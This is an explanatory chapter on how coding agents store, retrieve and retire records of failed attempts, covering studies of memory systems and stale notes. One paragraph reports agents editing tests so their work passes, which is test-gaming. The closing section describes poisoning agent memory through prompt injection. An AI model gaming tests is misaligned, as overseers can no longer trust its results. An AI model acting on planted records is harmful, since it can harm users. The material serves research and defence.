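When a program can reliably recognise a mistake, an automated check is usually better than a written note. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models followed preferences from users' earlier corrections. The models met 31.6% of the requirements without any rules, 55.0% with written rules, and 70.1% when the rules specified where they applied and a checker tested the work against them. Showing only the relevant written rules gave 54.0%, so the gain did not come from giving the agent less text. However, the study had only 29 requirements and did not separate the effect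 of checking from that of the more precise rules.

Written instructions in real projects also have uneven effects. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared 2,053 instructions with the commits agents made under them. For 54.4% of the instructions, agents complied in every relevant commit, and for 37.3% they complied in none. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, so results for individual instructions are uncertain.

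Instructions are hard to convert into correct checks. Voria and colleagues had a model write scripts for 6,552 instructions that seemed checkable, and 62.9% of the instructions got a script that passed the automatic tests. They examined 94 of these scripts and found that 71.3% did what the instruction required. These figures suggest that about 45% of the instructions got a correct check. The most common error was to treat an example in the instruction as the requirement. A script with this error might search only for the function name in pull request 812 and miss the same loop elsewhere.

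A team should therefore try a new check on code that breaks the rule, on correct code that looks similar, and on an unrelated change. Srikanth recommends the same three trials for written review rules.

An automated rule can also come with instructions for fixing violations. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team whose agents wrote a codebase of about a million lines. When documentation does not work well enough, the team turns the rule into code and puts repair instructions in the linters' error messages, so the agent gets the advice when it makes the mistake. This might have helped Codex with the build step it missed in Dosu's sessions. Lopopolo gives no measurements of the effect.

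Tests need an explanation too, because agents sometimes change them. Liang and colleagues had models repair outdated tests for code that was correct, and the models often wrote in their notes that they should update a test whenever it disagreed with the code. With notes from ten such sessions, Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of tasks in a benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, compared with 29% without any notes. The notes barely affected Fable 5. In the payment test, a comment that mentions the double charge and links to the record would give an agent a reason to leave the test alone.

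Text is still necessary where a decision depends on judgement. Srikanth reports that in OpenAI's own test, the company's review agent found 98% of the required problems when given written rules and 58.3% without them. The rules covered matters such as compatibility with older programs, while ordinary automated tests still handled formatting and other mechanical checks. Text also suits dead ends that leave no code behind, such as a method that was too slow. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) argues similarly for decision records, which preserve reasoning that neither the code nor the tests can show.

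The payment loop needs both a test and a written record. The test may exist only on the rejected branch, in which case deleting the branch would delete the test too. Someone therefore has to add the test to the main branch, where it passes now and will fail if an agent writes the same loop again. The commit that adds the test is also a good place to link to the record.

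## Storing records and showing them at the right moment

The record of the shop's payment loop is useful only if an agent reads it before writing the same loop again. Suppose a month later a developer asks an agent to make refunds more reliable. The agent has no reason to expect a record about charges, so the team can't count on it to search for one. Whether the agent sees the record depends on where the team keeps the record and what loads it into the agent's context.

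### Four places to keep a record

| Place | Who can see it | Follows branches? | How an agent finds it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versioned file in the repository | Everyone with a copy of the code | Yes | The harness loads it, or the agent searches the files | Writing and review, plus context in every session that loads it |
| Closed pull request or issue | Everyone with access to the project on the hosting site | No | Keyword search on the site, if the agent thinks of it | No extra writing, but a lot of reading |
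| Read-only archive of transcripts | One user, unless the team shares it | No | Text search through the files | No extra writing, but very long files |
| Database searched by similarity | Whoever has access to the service | Not by itself | Automatic comparison with the new task | A model call for each entry and a service to run |

A record of a failed attempt that is committed with the faulty code stays on the rejected branch unless somebody adds it to the main version. Even then, agents on older branches won't have it until those branches are updated with the latest changes. Notes stored outside the repository can instead reach agents working on branches the notes weren't written for. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps one folder of automatic notes for all of a repository's working copies on a machine, so a note about one branch also appears in sessions on the others.

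A closed pull request keeps the code, the test results and any discussion together, and the agent can see it from any branch. However, many pull requests are rejected without an explanation. A short record in the repository can link to the pull request, so that the agent at least knows where to look.

An archive of transcripts also contains the failed attempts that nobody thought worth writing down. A small program can present past sessions as a read-only folder inside the project, with one file per session, so the agent can search them with the commands it uses for code. The program has to convert the logs to a common format, because each product saves them differently. Logs can contain passwords and personal data, so a team should be more careful about sharing them than about sharing code.

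Finding and reading the right transcript is hard, though. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose from 300 transcripts of earlier bug fixes, each 55,000 to 170,000 tokens long. The agent picked the one labelled as related to its task 22% of the time, or 35% when it could browse summaries instead. Given the right transcript, it solved 24 of 99 tasks, compared with 23 without memory. Its runs were shorter, as runs with full transcripts were in *MemDev-Bench*, but each task cost 70% more.

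GitHub's Copilot Memory is an example of a hosted database. Initially, in January 2026, GitHub gave each new session the most recent memories for the repository instead of using a similarity search. According to GitHub's documentation, the database can also hold facts from pull requests that a maintainer closed without merging, so the agent has to check each fact against the current branch before using it.

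GitHub compared its coding agent with and without this memory in everyday use. Developers merged 90% of the agent's pull requests with memory and 83% without, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. GitHub was testing its own product, and a merged change isn't necessarily correct. But the comparison is rare evidence from real work, and it suggests that short facts about a repository can be useful even without a sophisticated search.

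### Why a similar record may not apply

Similarity search uses an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts about similar subjects get similar lists. The search converts the description of the new task in the same way and returns the records whose lists are closest to the task's list.

Closeness reflects what a text is about, so a search can return a record whose advice doesn't apply to the task. The payment record, for example, would probably match a task about retrying a page that reads an order's status, because both mention orders, timeouts and retries, but its warning doesn't apply there. A basic search also returns the nearest record even when nothing in the store is relevant, unless it has a minimum score or a second step that can reject every candidate.

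### REM: a short document first, details after a failure

REM, a memory system from researchers at Yale and Amazon, controls what the agent sees during a session as well as what the search finds. It works in five steps:

1. **Condense the transcript.** A program removes the command output from an old transcript. A model then extracts details such as the files, the cause of the bug, the approach to the fix and the tests. The result is a document of about 270 tokens in four phases: locating the fault, understanding it, fixing it and verifying the fix.
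2. **Choose a document.** Similarity search finds the five documents closest to the new task, and a model picks one. It can't answer that none of them fits.
3. **Show it at the start.** The agent reads the document before doing anything else, and the document stays in its context.
4. **Withhold the details.** A longer record, with the actual edits and checks from the old session, stays hidden until the agent first fails a validation, meaning a test or another check of its work. This happened in 58% of runs.
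5. **Remove the details.** The longer record appears once and then disappears from the context, so that it doesn't keep pulling the agent towards another task's solution.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 99 bug-fixing tasks, with three runs per task and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent. They also varied the treatment of the longer record:

| What the agent received | Tasks resolved | Cost per task (tokens weighted by price) |
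|---|---|---|
| No memory | 24.9% | 452,000 |
| Short document only | 26.9% | 374,000 |
| Document, and the longer record at the first edit | 25.3% | 423,000 |
| Document, and the longer record after a failure, left in place | 24.9% | 353,000 |
| Document, and the longer record after a failure, then removed (REM) | 27.6% | 374,000 |

The agent with REM resolved 2.7 percentage points more than the agent without memory. Only the agent with REM succeeded in 20 of the 297 pairs of runs (a rescue rate of 6.7%), and only the agent without it succeeded in 12 (a harm rate of 4.0%). A difference of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.22), even though REM did better in all three rounds. The 17% reduction in cost is more convincing, and the average run time also fell from 11.9 minutes to 8.8.

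Most of the benefit seems to come from the short document. Even with careful timing, the longer record added only two successes in 297 runs. Showing it earlier or leaving it in place gave lower scores, but none of these differences was significant. It therefore makes sense for a team copying part of REM to start with the document, which is also the easiest part to build.

REM's search found the labelled transcript for 68.7% of the tasks, compared with 55.6% for the best of four other memory systems. The figures for the other systems come from an earlier study with different settings, so the comparison isn't quite even. More accurate search might not have helped the agent much. When the researchers supplied a similar document from the correct transcript, the agent solved 26 tasks in a single run, about as many as with the documents REM had found.

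The researchers also compared Sonnet 4.5 with four other models, using one run per task. The three weakest models, including Sonnet 4.5, resolved at most 31.3% of the tasks by themselves and gained between 1.0 and 4.1 points with the short document. The two strongest resolved more than 47% by themselves and lost between 2.0 and 9.1 points with every form of memory. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. Giving the strong models the correct document didn't prevent the losses, so poor search doesn't explain them. Chen and colleagues think the document displaces the reasoning of an agent that would have found the bug without help.

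The smallest of these losses is two tasks out of 99, in a single run. The losses still fit the results of *VibeMemBench*, where lessons helped mainly on tasks that a model didn't reliably solve without them. Before giving records to a new model, a team should test the model on some of the team's own tasks with and without the records. REM's documents came from successful sessions, so the experiment is better evidence about when to show a record than about the value of recording failures.

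### Files that load in every session

The surest way to show an agent a record is to put it in the instruction file, which the harness loads every time. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found such a file in the top folder of 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instruction files help coding agents. Four agents worked on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and on 138 tasks from 12 smaller projects whose developers had written an instruction file. Model-generated files lowered the resolution rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, and raised the cost by 20% and 23%. The developers' files raised the resolution rate by 2.4% and the cost by up to 19%. None of these changes in the resolution rate was statistically significant, but the developers' files did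 significantly better than the generated ones.

The cost rose because the agents followed the instructions. They ran more tests, and they searched and read more files. When an instruction file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, the agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, but they almost never used it otherwise. Many instruction files contained an overview of the code, but this didn't help the agents reach the relevant files sooner. One small model searched for the instruction file and reread it, although the text was already in its context.

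Other experiments found different effects on cost. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) cites one in which an AGENTS.md file reduced cost by about 20%. The content of the file may explain some of the difference. One project in Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), a compiler called opshin, has an instruction file with a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.7 times per task on average. With the file, it did so 2.4 times, and the average session shrank from 45 to 34 minutes. These results come from only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the fact, but such a warning could plausibly save time.

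Across the 17 tasks in the study, neither Claude Code nor Codex solved noticeably more with the instruction file or with a set of pages to consult when needed. However, an experiment this small would miss a 30-point difference almost half the time. Khatri also looked at runs that had narrowly failed and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge of the repository. In one, the agent was supposed to renew a login token before it expired but wrote code that retried after a failure. A record of an earlier attempt that a reviewer had rejected for the same reason might have covered that mistake, which a general instruction file would be unlikely to include.

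These results support reserving the instruction file for warnings that most sessions need, such as the one about the slow test suite. The payment record concerns a small part of the shop's code, so loading it in every session would mostly be a waste. Anthropic describes rules in Claude Code that load only when the agent reads a file matching a pattern, such as any file in the payments folder. The agent working on refunds would see the first two rows of the record when it opened the payment code. None of these studies tested such rules, but they keep the record out of unrelated sessions and don't depend on the agent deciding to search.

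### Agents working at the same time

Even a good store may not get records to agents in time when several work in parallel. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which four agents shared a log of their attempts and a set of notes while rewriting an XML-parsing library in assembly language. Two agents started from the same version and chose the same next feature, a check for duplicate attribute names. One submitted it, and two minutes later the other submitted a nearly identical change that got the same score. The second agent had read the shared log only at the start of its session.

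Both agents noticed the duplication. The second then posted a note claiming the next feature. The first agent had not checked the notes since then, and it built the same feature and submitted it first. The notes were more useful for older work. On another task, an agent found a two-hour-old note about a missing formatting feature and used it to improve the best program so far. Two other agents then added the same feature again.

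Messages between agents have similar limits. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two agents separate requests that required changes to the same code. On the harder pairs, a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests satisfied both 62% of the time. Two agents working in parallel did so 16% of the time. Letting them exchange messages through a shared file raised this to 20% but cost more. Two agents working one after the other satisfied both requests 54% of the time, for about the same cost as working in parallel without messages. Working in sequence is a good option for two agents but impractical for a hundred.

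The second agent in such a sequence overwrote the first agent's work in 30% of handoffs when it could see the history of the first agent's edits, compared with 15% when it saw only the current code. The transcripts suggest that agents with the history often compared those edits with their own request and replaced them as mistaken attempts. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and built on it. An agent can therefore mistake a bare list of changes for a list of failures, which is another reason to record why somebody made a change and whether it was accepted.

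An agent can also ask for information when it needs it. In *Ask on Demand* (2026), several agents attempt the same task separately. When one gets stuck, it writes a request describing what it needs, what it already knows and which decision depends on the answer. A small model, trained on whether earlier requests improved the team's result, approves or denies the request. If it approves, a keyword search through the other agents' histories picks the most relevant agent, and a model answers from that agent's records without interrupting the agent.

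On AppWorld, a test in which agents carry out tasks across several apps, three agents using this method completed 62.8% of the tasks, compared with 53.9% without communication, and used 9% more tokens. They completed 56.7% when the system approved every request, so filtering the requests seems to matter. On a simulated shopping site, success rose from 42.5% to 45.5% with 8% fewer tokens. Neither test involves work on a repository. The method also requires an agent to realise that it needs help. The two agents in the XML project didn't realise this, because each was making good progress on a feature it believed nobody else was building.

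Zhang and colleagues prevent duplication by assigning the work centrally. Their agents don't carry conversations over from one session to the next. A program keeps all the results, an advisor agent reads a summary of them, and each of the other agents receives a different experiment. The summary separates experiments that ran properly but brought no improvement from those that crashed or contained a bug, so a faulty attempt doesn't count as evidence against the idea.

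When the researchers withheld the advisor's assignments on the XML task, all three working agents added the same feature in each of three runs. The advisor used less than 0.6% of the tokens. This arrangement suits a team of agents with one goal and an automatic score. It is harder to set up in a codebase where many developers send their own agents on unrelated tasks. Even there, a ticket that only one agent can hold would be more reliable than a note that others may not read in time.

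### Using past failures without showing them

The working agents in that system never see the full history, only the task that follows from it. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) go further and keep the history from the agent entirely. They aim to produce better transcripts for training coding models, and they start with five earlier attempts at each of 300 issues.

Repeated attempts were very similar. On issues where all five attempts failed, the files that any two attempts changed overlapped by 84% on average, and on 93 of 198 such issues every attempt changed exactly the same files. These may well have been the right files, but the overlap shows that an agent that simply tries again rarely moves to a new part of the codebase.

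SWE-Trail looks for the point where earlier attempts went wrong. On one issue, every failed attempt had edited the code and then kept reading files without running the tests. When a new attempt reaches the same situation, the system prompts the agent to propose several next actions without telling it about the earlier failures. The system briefly tries two of them from the same starting point, such as reading more files and running the tests, and continues with the one that makes clearly better progress.

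A large model trained on the resulting transcripts solved 65.7% of the tasks in one benchmark and 42.8% in another, 2.3 and 1.6 percentage points more than a model trained on ordinary independent attempts. Some of that gain comes from comparing two actions, even without the history. Compared with the same procedure without any history, the differences were 2.2 and 0.9 points, and both intervals include zero.

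When the researchers instead showed the agent advice from the earlier attempts, the model trained on the resulting transcripts scored 1.3 and 2.8 points lower than the one trained on ordinary attempts. That model was trained on sessions that contained advice and then tested without it, whereas an agent with a memory store can still consult its records while it works. The result is therefore not evidence against showing records to a working agent.

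Comparing actions as SWE-Trail does requires a harness that can restore an earlier state of the session and run two versions of it side by side. A team can also use past failures more simply, by changing the harness. In the study by Ye and colleagues, several of the plain retries failed because the agent declared the task done without editing any source file. A harness that sends the agent back to work when this happens would address the failure in every session, without any agent having to read a record about it.

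## Recognising records that no longer hold

Suppose the shop's payment provider begins to recognise repeated charges without relying on a key. Retrying with a new key is now harmless, so the record of the rejected payment loop is out of date. No agent will discover this while working on the code, because every agent that reads the record avoids the loop. The record lists this change as a reason to reopen the question, but somebody still has to notice that it has happened.

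Outdated warnings are harder to catch than outdated directions. If a project's notes name a test folder that has since moved, the first agent to look there gets an error. An outdated warning causes no error as long as agents obey it. Delivering records more reliably makes this problem worse, because if every agent sees the warning, none will try the forbidden approach by accident and find that it now works.

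### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described this problem in people and organisations and called it the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and then avoided cold ones too. A learner usually repeats what worked and drops what failed. It soon discovers that it has overrated an option because it keeps using it, but it gets no further evidence about an option it has underrated and dropped.

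If a team bans any approach the first time it fails, bad luck can lead it to ban most of its good approaches along with nearly all its poor ones. Suppose a good approach works in 80% of attempts. It has a 20% chance of being banned after the first attempt and a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of being banned by the fifth. A poor approach that works only 30% of the time has a 3% chance of surviving three attempts.

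The team could instead make two attempts and ban the approach only if both fail. That would ban the good approach 4% of the time, but it would allow the poor one 51% of the time, compared with 30% after a single attempt. Denrell and March also found that protecting learners against rejecting good options makes them persist longer with bad ones.

The calculation assumes that each attempt is an independent draw. That is wrong for a loop that charges twice whenever its test runs, but closer to the truth for an agent's attempt at a whole task, since about 30% of plain retries succeeded after a failure in the study by Ye and colleagues. Denrell (2024) showed in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias also arises when a learner tries the disfavoured option less often, so softening a ban from "never" to "rarely" would not remove it.

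### Lessons written after bad luck

Language models can draw lessons from failures that were only bad luck. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) invented 256 routine jobs, each with two interchangeable tools. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its past runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. In a scripted run, an agent chose the better tool, which failed because of a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run, given the lesson and the complete record of both tools.

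Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson and 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant fact in its place. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. When the worse tool had succeeded by luck, the lesson made almost no difference (0.4% against 0.3%).

Some of the switching was defensible, because a recent failure could be a sign of a lasting fault when the record had no information on whether failures were independent. The effect in those cases was 18.1 percentage points. It was 4.2 points where the record listed failures as independent one-off events, and those choices were clearly mistakes.

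Nakayashiki also changed the instructions for writing lessons. Asking the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand reduced the rate of wrong choices to 7.5%. Another version, which used the same instruction after successes and failures and let the model say that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%. That version changed two things at once, so it's unclear which helped. Still, a team that has a model write its failure records could easily let it answer that there is no lesson. The jobs were imaginary and no agent ran a tool, so the size of the effect in real codebases is unknown.

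A lesson can also forbid more than the agent tried. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) describes an agent that had made one combination in a gem-combining game, jade with opal, and got worthless slag. Its later instructions prohibited any combination at the two higher levels, which ruled out the experiments that could have proved the rule wrong.

### A recovered server that nobody tried

A warning can also be right at first and then become outdated. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari simulated this in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), using two servers and 16 agents that each had one job to complete before a deadline. Server A was down for two rounds, then recovered and could take six jobs per round. Server B could take two per round throughout. The status report ran two rounds late, so it still listed A as unavailable after the recovery.

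To see whether any agent would try A, the researchers sent them all to B for the first two rounds, then let the 12 with unfinished jobs choose freely. Their instructions said that the report described an earlier round and that capacity could change, and half of the groups were also reminded of the report's age. No agent chose A in any of the 1,152 decisions, half made by GPT-6 Luna and half by Claude Haiku 5.5.

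The researchers then added 69 words explaining that A might recover once and would stay up afterwards, without saying when. This barely helped agents given a compact status report, who chose A in about 1% of decisions. With a longer version of the report, Luna chose A in 58% of decisions and Haiku in 99%. Most of that difference probably came from the timestamps. The compact report gave one observation time for both servers, and in a separate test, giving each server its own raised the share of decisions choosing A by 91.7 percentage points for Luna and 70.8 for Haiku. But the timestamps were not enough on their own, since agents that saw the longer report without the explanation never tried A.

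A single recorded success also changed many agents' choices. In another test, one agent had used A successfully, and nine agents had one round left. When agents had the explanation, a one-line record of that success raised the share choosing A by 68.5 percentage points for Luna and 75.0 for Haiku. All nine Haiku agents then chose A, which had room for six, and left B idle. In a codebase, news that an old approach works again could similarly lead several agents to build the same thing.

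This was a simulation of two servers, and no agent wrote any code. A coding agent can often test an old claim with one command, whereas trying server A in the simulation used up one of the agent's few rounds. The result still suggests that a failure record should say what might change as well as when the failure happened. If the record gives only a date, the agent has to work out for itself that the cause may be gone.

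### Outdated notes that cause errors

Agents don't always correct a record that leads them into an error. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, took three outdated lines from the instruction files of real repositories. They had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix 22 bugs with each line left as it was, corrected or removed, in 732 runs.

One of the lines gave the test command for pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs. The tests had moved to a new folder in July 2026, but the outdated line still gave the old path. Agents used that path in 78 of 80 runs with the line. The command found no tests, but the agents had passed its output through a program that shortened it, and the system reported success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check after the repair tested nothing.

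The agents fixed nearly every bug anyway, usually finding the right path within a few steps. They mentioned the outdated line to the user in only 21 of the 133 runs in which they had used an old path, and they didn't change an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. They might have done so if asked, but a team can't rely on ordinary bug fixes to keep its notes current. Correcting a line also worked better than deleting it. When the line about where to add new components was deleted, agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs, but they never did when it was corrected.

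A change that causes no error is harder to detect. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models use small calendar, task and mail services that accepted outdated requests without returning an error. For example, after the field for an event's participants was renamed, one service ignored the old name but still reported success. When the documentation left out what a value meant, agents completed 63% of tasks without experience, 100% with current experience and 23% with outdated experience.

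With complete documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded in 46% of tasks. Adding a version number and a notice that the service had changed raised this only to 50%. The notice gave no details of the change, which may be why it helped so little, as with the unexplained timestamps in the server simulation. Telling the agents to read back the stored result and correct any mismatch raised success to 91%, but took 6.5 model calls per task, compared with 2.9 for agents whose experience was current.

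### How Copilot checks its memories

GitHub built a check into the memory it released for its Copilot agents in January 2026. An agent stores each fact with a reason and citations to the supporting lines of code. In GitHub's example, an agent reviewing a pull request sees the same version number change in the client code, the server code and the documentation. It stores the rule that the three must match, citing each place.

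A later agent receives the fact at the start of its session, with an instruction to open the cited lines on its own branch before relying on the fact. If the lines are missing or contradict the fact, the agent should store a corrected version. If they support the fact and it proves useful, the agent stores it again, which renews its date. By November 2026, according to VS Code's documentation, agents could instead vote a memory up or down. Copilot deletes memories that go unused for 28 days. GitHub considered using a background service to clean up the whole store, but that would have been complex and expensive, and agents would still have had to compare memories with their own branch.

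GitHub's engineers then planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. They report that agents noticed the contradictions and corrected the memories in every case, but don't say how many there were. A skilled attacker could plant more convincing memories. In another test, the engineers filled the store with memories from abandoned branches. Memory still raised the precision of Copilot's code reviews (the share of comments that were right) by 3% and their recall (the share of problems found) by 4%.

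In everyday use, memory raised the merge rate of the coding agent's pull requests from 83% to 90%, and positive feedback on code reviews rose from 75% to 77%. GitHub, the vendor, ran all of these tests itself, and none compared memories that agents check with memories that they use unchecked. The gains therefore support the product as a whole but provide little evidence about the effect of checking memories.

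In March 2026, GitHub turned the feature on by default for individual subscribers, promising in *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) that "stale or inaccurate context is never used." The evidence does not support so strong a claim, because the check depends on a model following an instruction. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), another study by Nakayashiki, gave agents a set of inherited memories with links to their sources, but let them open only a few of the links. Agents checked a stated constraint in about one case in five. After a newer record had withdrawn the constraint, about three in four decisions still followed it.

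The follow-up, *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026), found that forcing a check of the critical record removed most of these errors. But the experimenter had to know in advance which record was critical. Copilot avoids this problem by instructing agents to check every memory they use, which is practical because each check requires reading only a few lines.

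Reading those lines may not show whether the record still holds, though. In *Semantic memory for coding agents needs a history*, Dolezal (2026) describes a comment in Dosu's own code. The team had written that one step would stay as it was "until we migrate it from Celery to DBOS" (both systems run background tasks). They moved that code a week after writing the comment and removed the Celery app two weeks later, but the comment was still there the following autumn. A memory that cited it would pass a quick check. Agents may also trust a written rule over the code in front of them. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026), agents followed the written standard in all 39 trials where it disagreed with working code, even where the result was worse code.

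### Does the check work for a rejected fix?

Copilot checks a memory against the current code, which never included the code of a rejected fix. According to GitHub's documentation, facts from pull requests closed without merging have no effect unless the current code supports them. According to another GitHub page, Copilot uses a memory only if the code behind it still exists.

This is sensible for a convention that appeared only on an abandoned branch, such as the use of a particular logging library, but wrong for a failure record. The payment loop is missing from the main version because a reviewer rejected it, and the record is meant to stop another agent from adding it. If the record cites the rejected lines, an agent that follows Copilot's rules will discard the record.

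The record could cite something that did enter the main version, such as the regression test for the double charge or the code that creates the key for each order. The check would then pass, but it would show only that the test or code is still there. If the provider changed how it handles repeated charges, the shop's repository need not change, so the outdated record would still pass.

The 28-day limit suits these records poorly too. An agent may not touch the payment retries for half a year, and by then Copilot would have deleted the unused warning. Lack of use is a reasonable sign that a coding convention has become irrelevant, but it isn't evidence that a warning about a rare mistake is out of date.

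A record of a rejected fix can link to the original transcript, as in the system by Lee and colleagues, so that its evidence doesn't depend on merged code. In three text-based games, their agents opened the linked evidence in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% of runs on hard ones. Across all their tests, wrong or misapplied lessons caused half as many failures when agents had the links as when they had only the lessons. But a transcript shows only what happened during its session, so an agent can use it to catch a lesson that was wrong from the start but not one that became wrong later.

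To find out whether the failure still occurs, an agent has to apply the rejected change to the current code and run the test again. It can do this only if the team has kept the commit, the test and a description of the conditions. Rerunning the test also takes much more work than reading three lines of code, so it makes sense for a few records at a time, but not every time an agent uses a record.

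### Replacing old values automatically

Some outdated facts don't need retesting because a newer fact contradicts them. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories*, tested a memory system that retires such facts automatically. It stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, for example that the login handler is named `authenticate_user`. When it receives a different value for the same subject and relation, it marks the old fact as expired and stops returning it.

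For the test, a model searched 707 real issues and their fixes from SWE-bench for a single value that had changed, such as a function name, a version number or a path. It found 130 usable cases. The memory received a sentence with the old value, then the same sentence with the new one. A 7-billion-parameter model then used what the memory returned to answer a question about the current value.

| | Similarity search | Similarity search, with a model reordering the results | Memory that retires old values |
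|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 57% | 59% | 91% |
| Old value given, when the model could decline to answer | 26% | 26% | 2% |
| Old value given, when it had to answer | 36% | 38% | about 0% |

The advantage is large but unsurprising. The two sentences carried no dates, and the search systems ignored the order they arrived in, so the model could only guess which was current. A fairer comparison would have given the model the date of each sentence. Yadav also works for the company that makes the memory, and the study kept only the cases where that product could extract both values cleanly, which were 130, or 18% of the issues. The study therefore supports automatic replacement for simple values, such as a version number or a path, but does not show whether it works for the other 82% of fixes.

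A system can miss a change even to a simple value. During the study, Yadav found that the system ignored punctuation and capital letters when it compared values, so it treated a change from `/API` to `/api` as a repetition and kept the old path.

Dating records is hard because somebody may save a fact long after it stopped being true. In Dolezal's example, an agent that reads a June blog post in December might save its description of the old task system with a December date. Dolezal also tested three small embedding models with queries about Dosu's system in June 2025 and in December 2025. Each model ranked the same undated fact first for both months. A memory therefore has to store when a fact applied and use that date to select results, rather than leave the selection to similarity search.

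Failure records rarely contain a value that a later change replaces. A record such as "Retrying with a new key charges twice" is treated as true until somebody tries it again and records a different result. The relevant change may also be described in quite different words, such as an announcement that the provider now compares order numbers. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that models struggle to make this kind of inference in everyday conversations, where a new event invalidates an old memory without any explicit reference to it.

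### When to test a warning again

If nothing in the repository shows that a warning is outdated, the team has to decide how long to trust it. A calculation with invented numbers shows when a retest is worthwhile. Suppose the causes of failures disappear at a rate of 5% a month, for example because a library is fixed. Once the cause is gone, the approach works in half of cases and fails for another reason in the rest. A retest takes one hour, and a working approach saves ten.

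After *t* months, the chance that the cause has gone is 1 − 0.95<sup>*t*</sup>. The expected saving is half of that chance times ten hours, or 5 × (1 − 0.95<sup>*t*</sup>) hours. This exceeds the one hour that retesting takes once 0.95<sup>*t*</sup> falls below 0.8, which happens after about 4.4 months. Counting in whole months, retesting saves time on average from month five.

| Months since the failure | Chance that the cause has gone | Expected saving (hours) | Saving minus cost (hours) |
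|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.93 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.13 | +0.13 |
| 12 | 46% | 2.30 | +1.30 |
| 24 | 71% | 3.54 | +2.54 |

At these rates, deleting every record after a month would remove 19 that still hold for each one that doesn't. The agent should therefore repeat the attempt when its record expires, and keep the record until the result is known. If the attempt fails the same way, the agent resets the expiry date.

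When retesting becomes worthwhile depends heavily on the assumptions. If causes disappear at 10% a month, retesting is worthwhile from month three, and at 2% only from month twelve. If a retest takes three hours, the wait grows to 18 months. If it takes five hours or more, retesting is never worthwhile, because the expected saving stays below five hours. The calculation also assumes that the record was correct when it was written. If one in five records described an approach that had worked all along, an immediate retest would take one hour and save two on average.

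Retesting a forbidden approach saves work only if somebody needs that approach. A team can wait until an agent has a task for which it would be useful, then retest it if the record is past its date. This avoids monthly experiments on code that nobody plans to change.

A known event is a better trigger for a retest than a date. If the attempt failed because of a bug with its own ticket, the agent can retest when the ticket is closed. If it failed because of a library's limitation, the agent can retest after the next major version. The agent should leave the payment record closed until one of its conditions for reopening is met, since time alone gives no reason to think that double charges have become harmless.

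Nobody has published the rate at which the causes of coding failures disappear, but a team can estimate its own by keeping the results of its retests. If 5 of 20 causes have disappeared after six months, the rate is about 4.7% a month. The retests should include some records that nobody suspects of being outdated, because retesting only the doubtful ones will make the estimate too high.

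## Protecting the records from tampering

Someone can also plant a false record. Suppose they write in the shop's notes that the team already tried the safe fix, one saved key per order, and that it broke production. An agent that relies on this entry may go back to creating a new key for each try, which would charge customers twice. The entry looks like any other warning from a colleague, and a person can plant it without access to the shop's servers if they have a way to get text into the notes.

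### From one reading to every session

A language model receives the user's request, the files it opens and the web pages it reads as one long text. It can't reliably tell which parts are instructions to follow and which are only material to work on. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in something the agent is likely to read, such as a web page, an email or a package's documentation. The agent may then follow them as if they came from the user.

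Without memory, the instructions disappear from the agent's context when the session ends. If the agent saves them, or a conclusion it drew from them, they can return in later sessions that never open the original page. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) compares these two cases to two attacks on websites. In the first, malicious code reaches only visitors who follow a prepared link. In the second, the site stores the code and serves it to everyone. In a shared codebase, a note that one agent commits to the repository can similarly reach every colleague whose agent loads the file.

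A poisoned record does harm only if something writes it into the store, it survives later summaries and clean-ups, a later session retrieves it, and the agent acts on it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four routes into the store. The agent may obey an explicit request to remember something, or decide that a text fits its standing instructions on what to save. The harness may include the text when it summarises a long session. Some agents turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. On the last three routes, the model decides what to store, so the record can read like the agent's own conclusion.

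### One poisoned result, followed through later sessions

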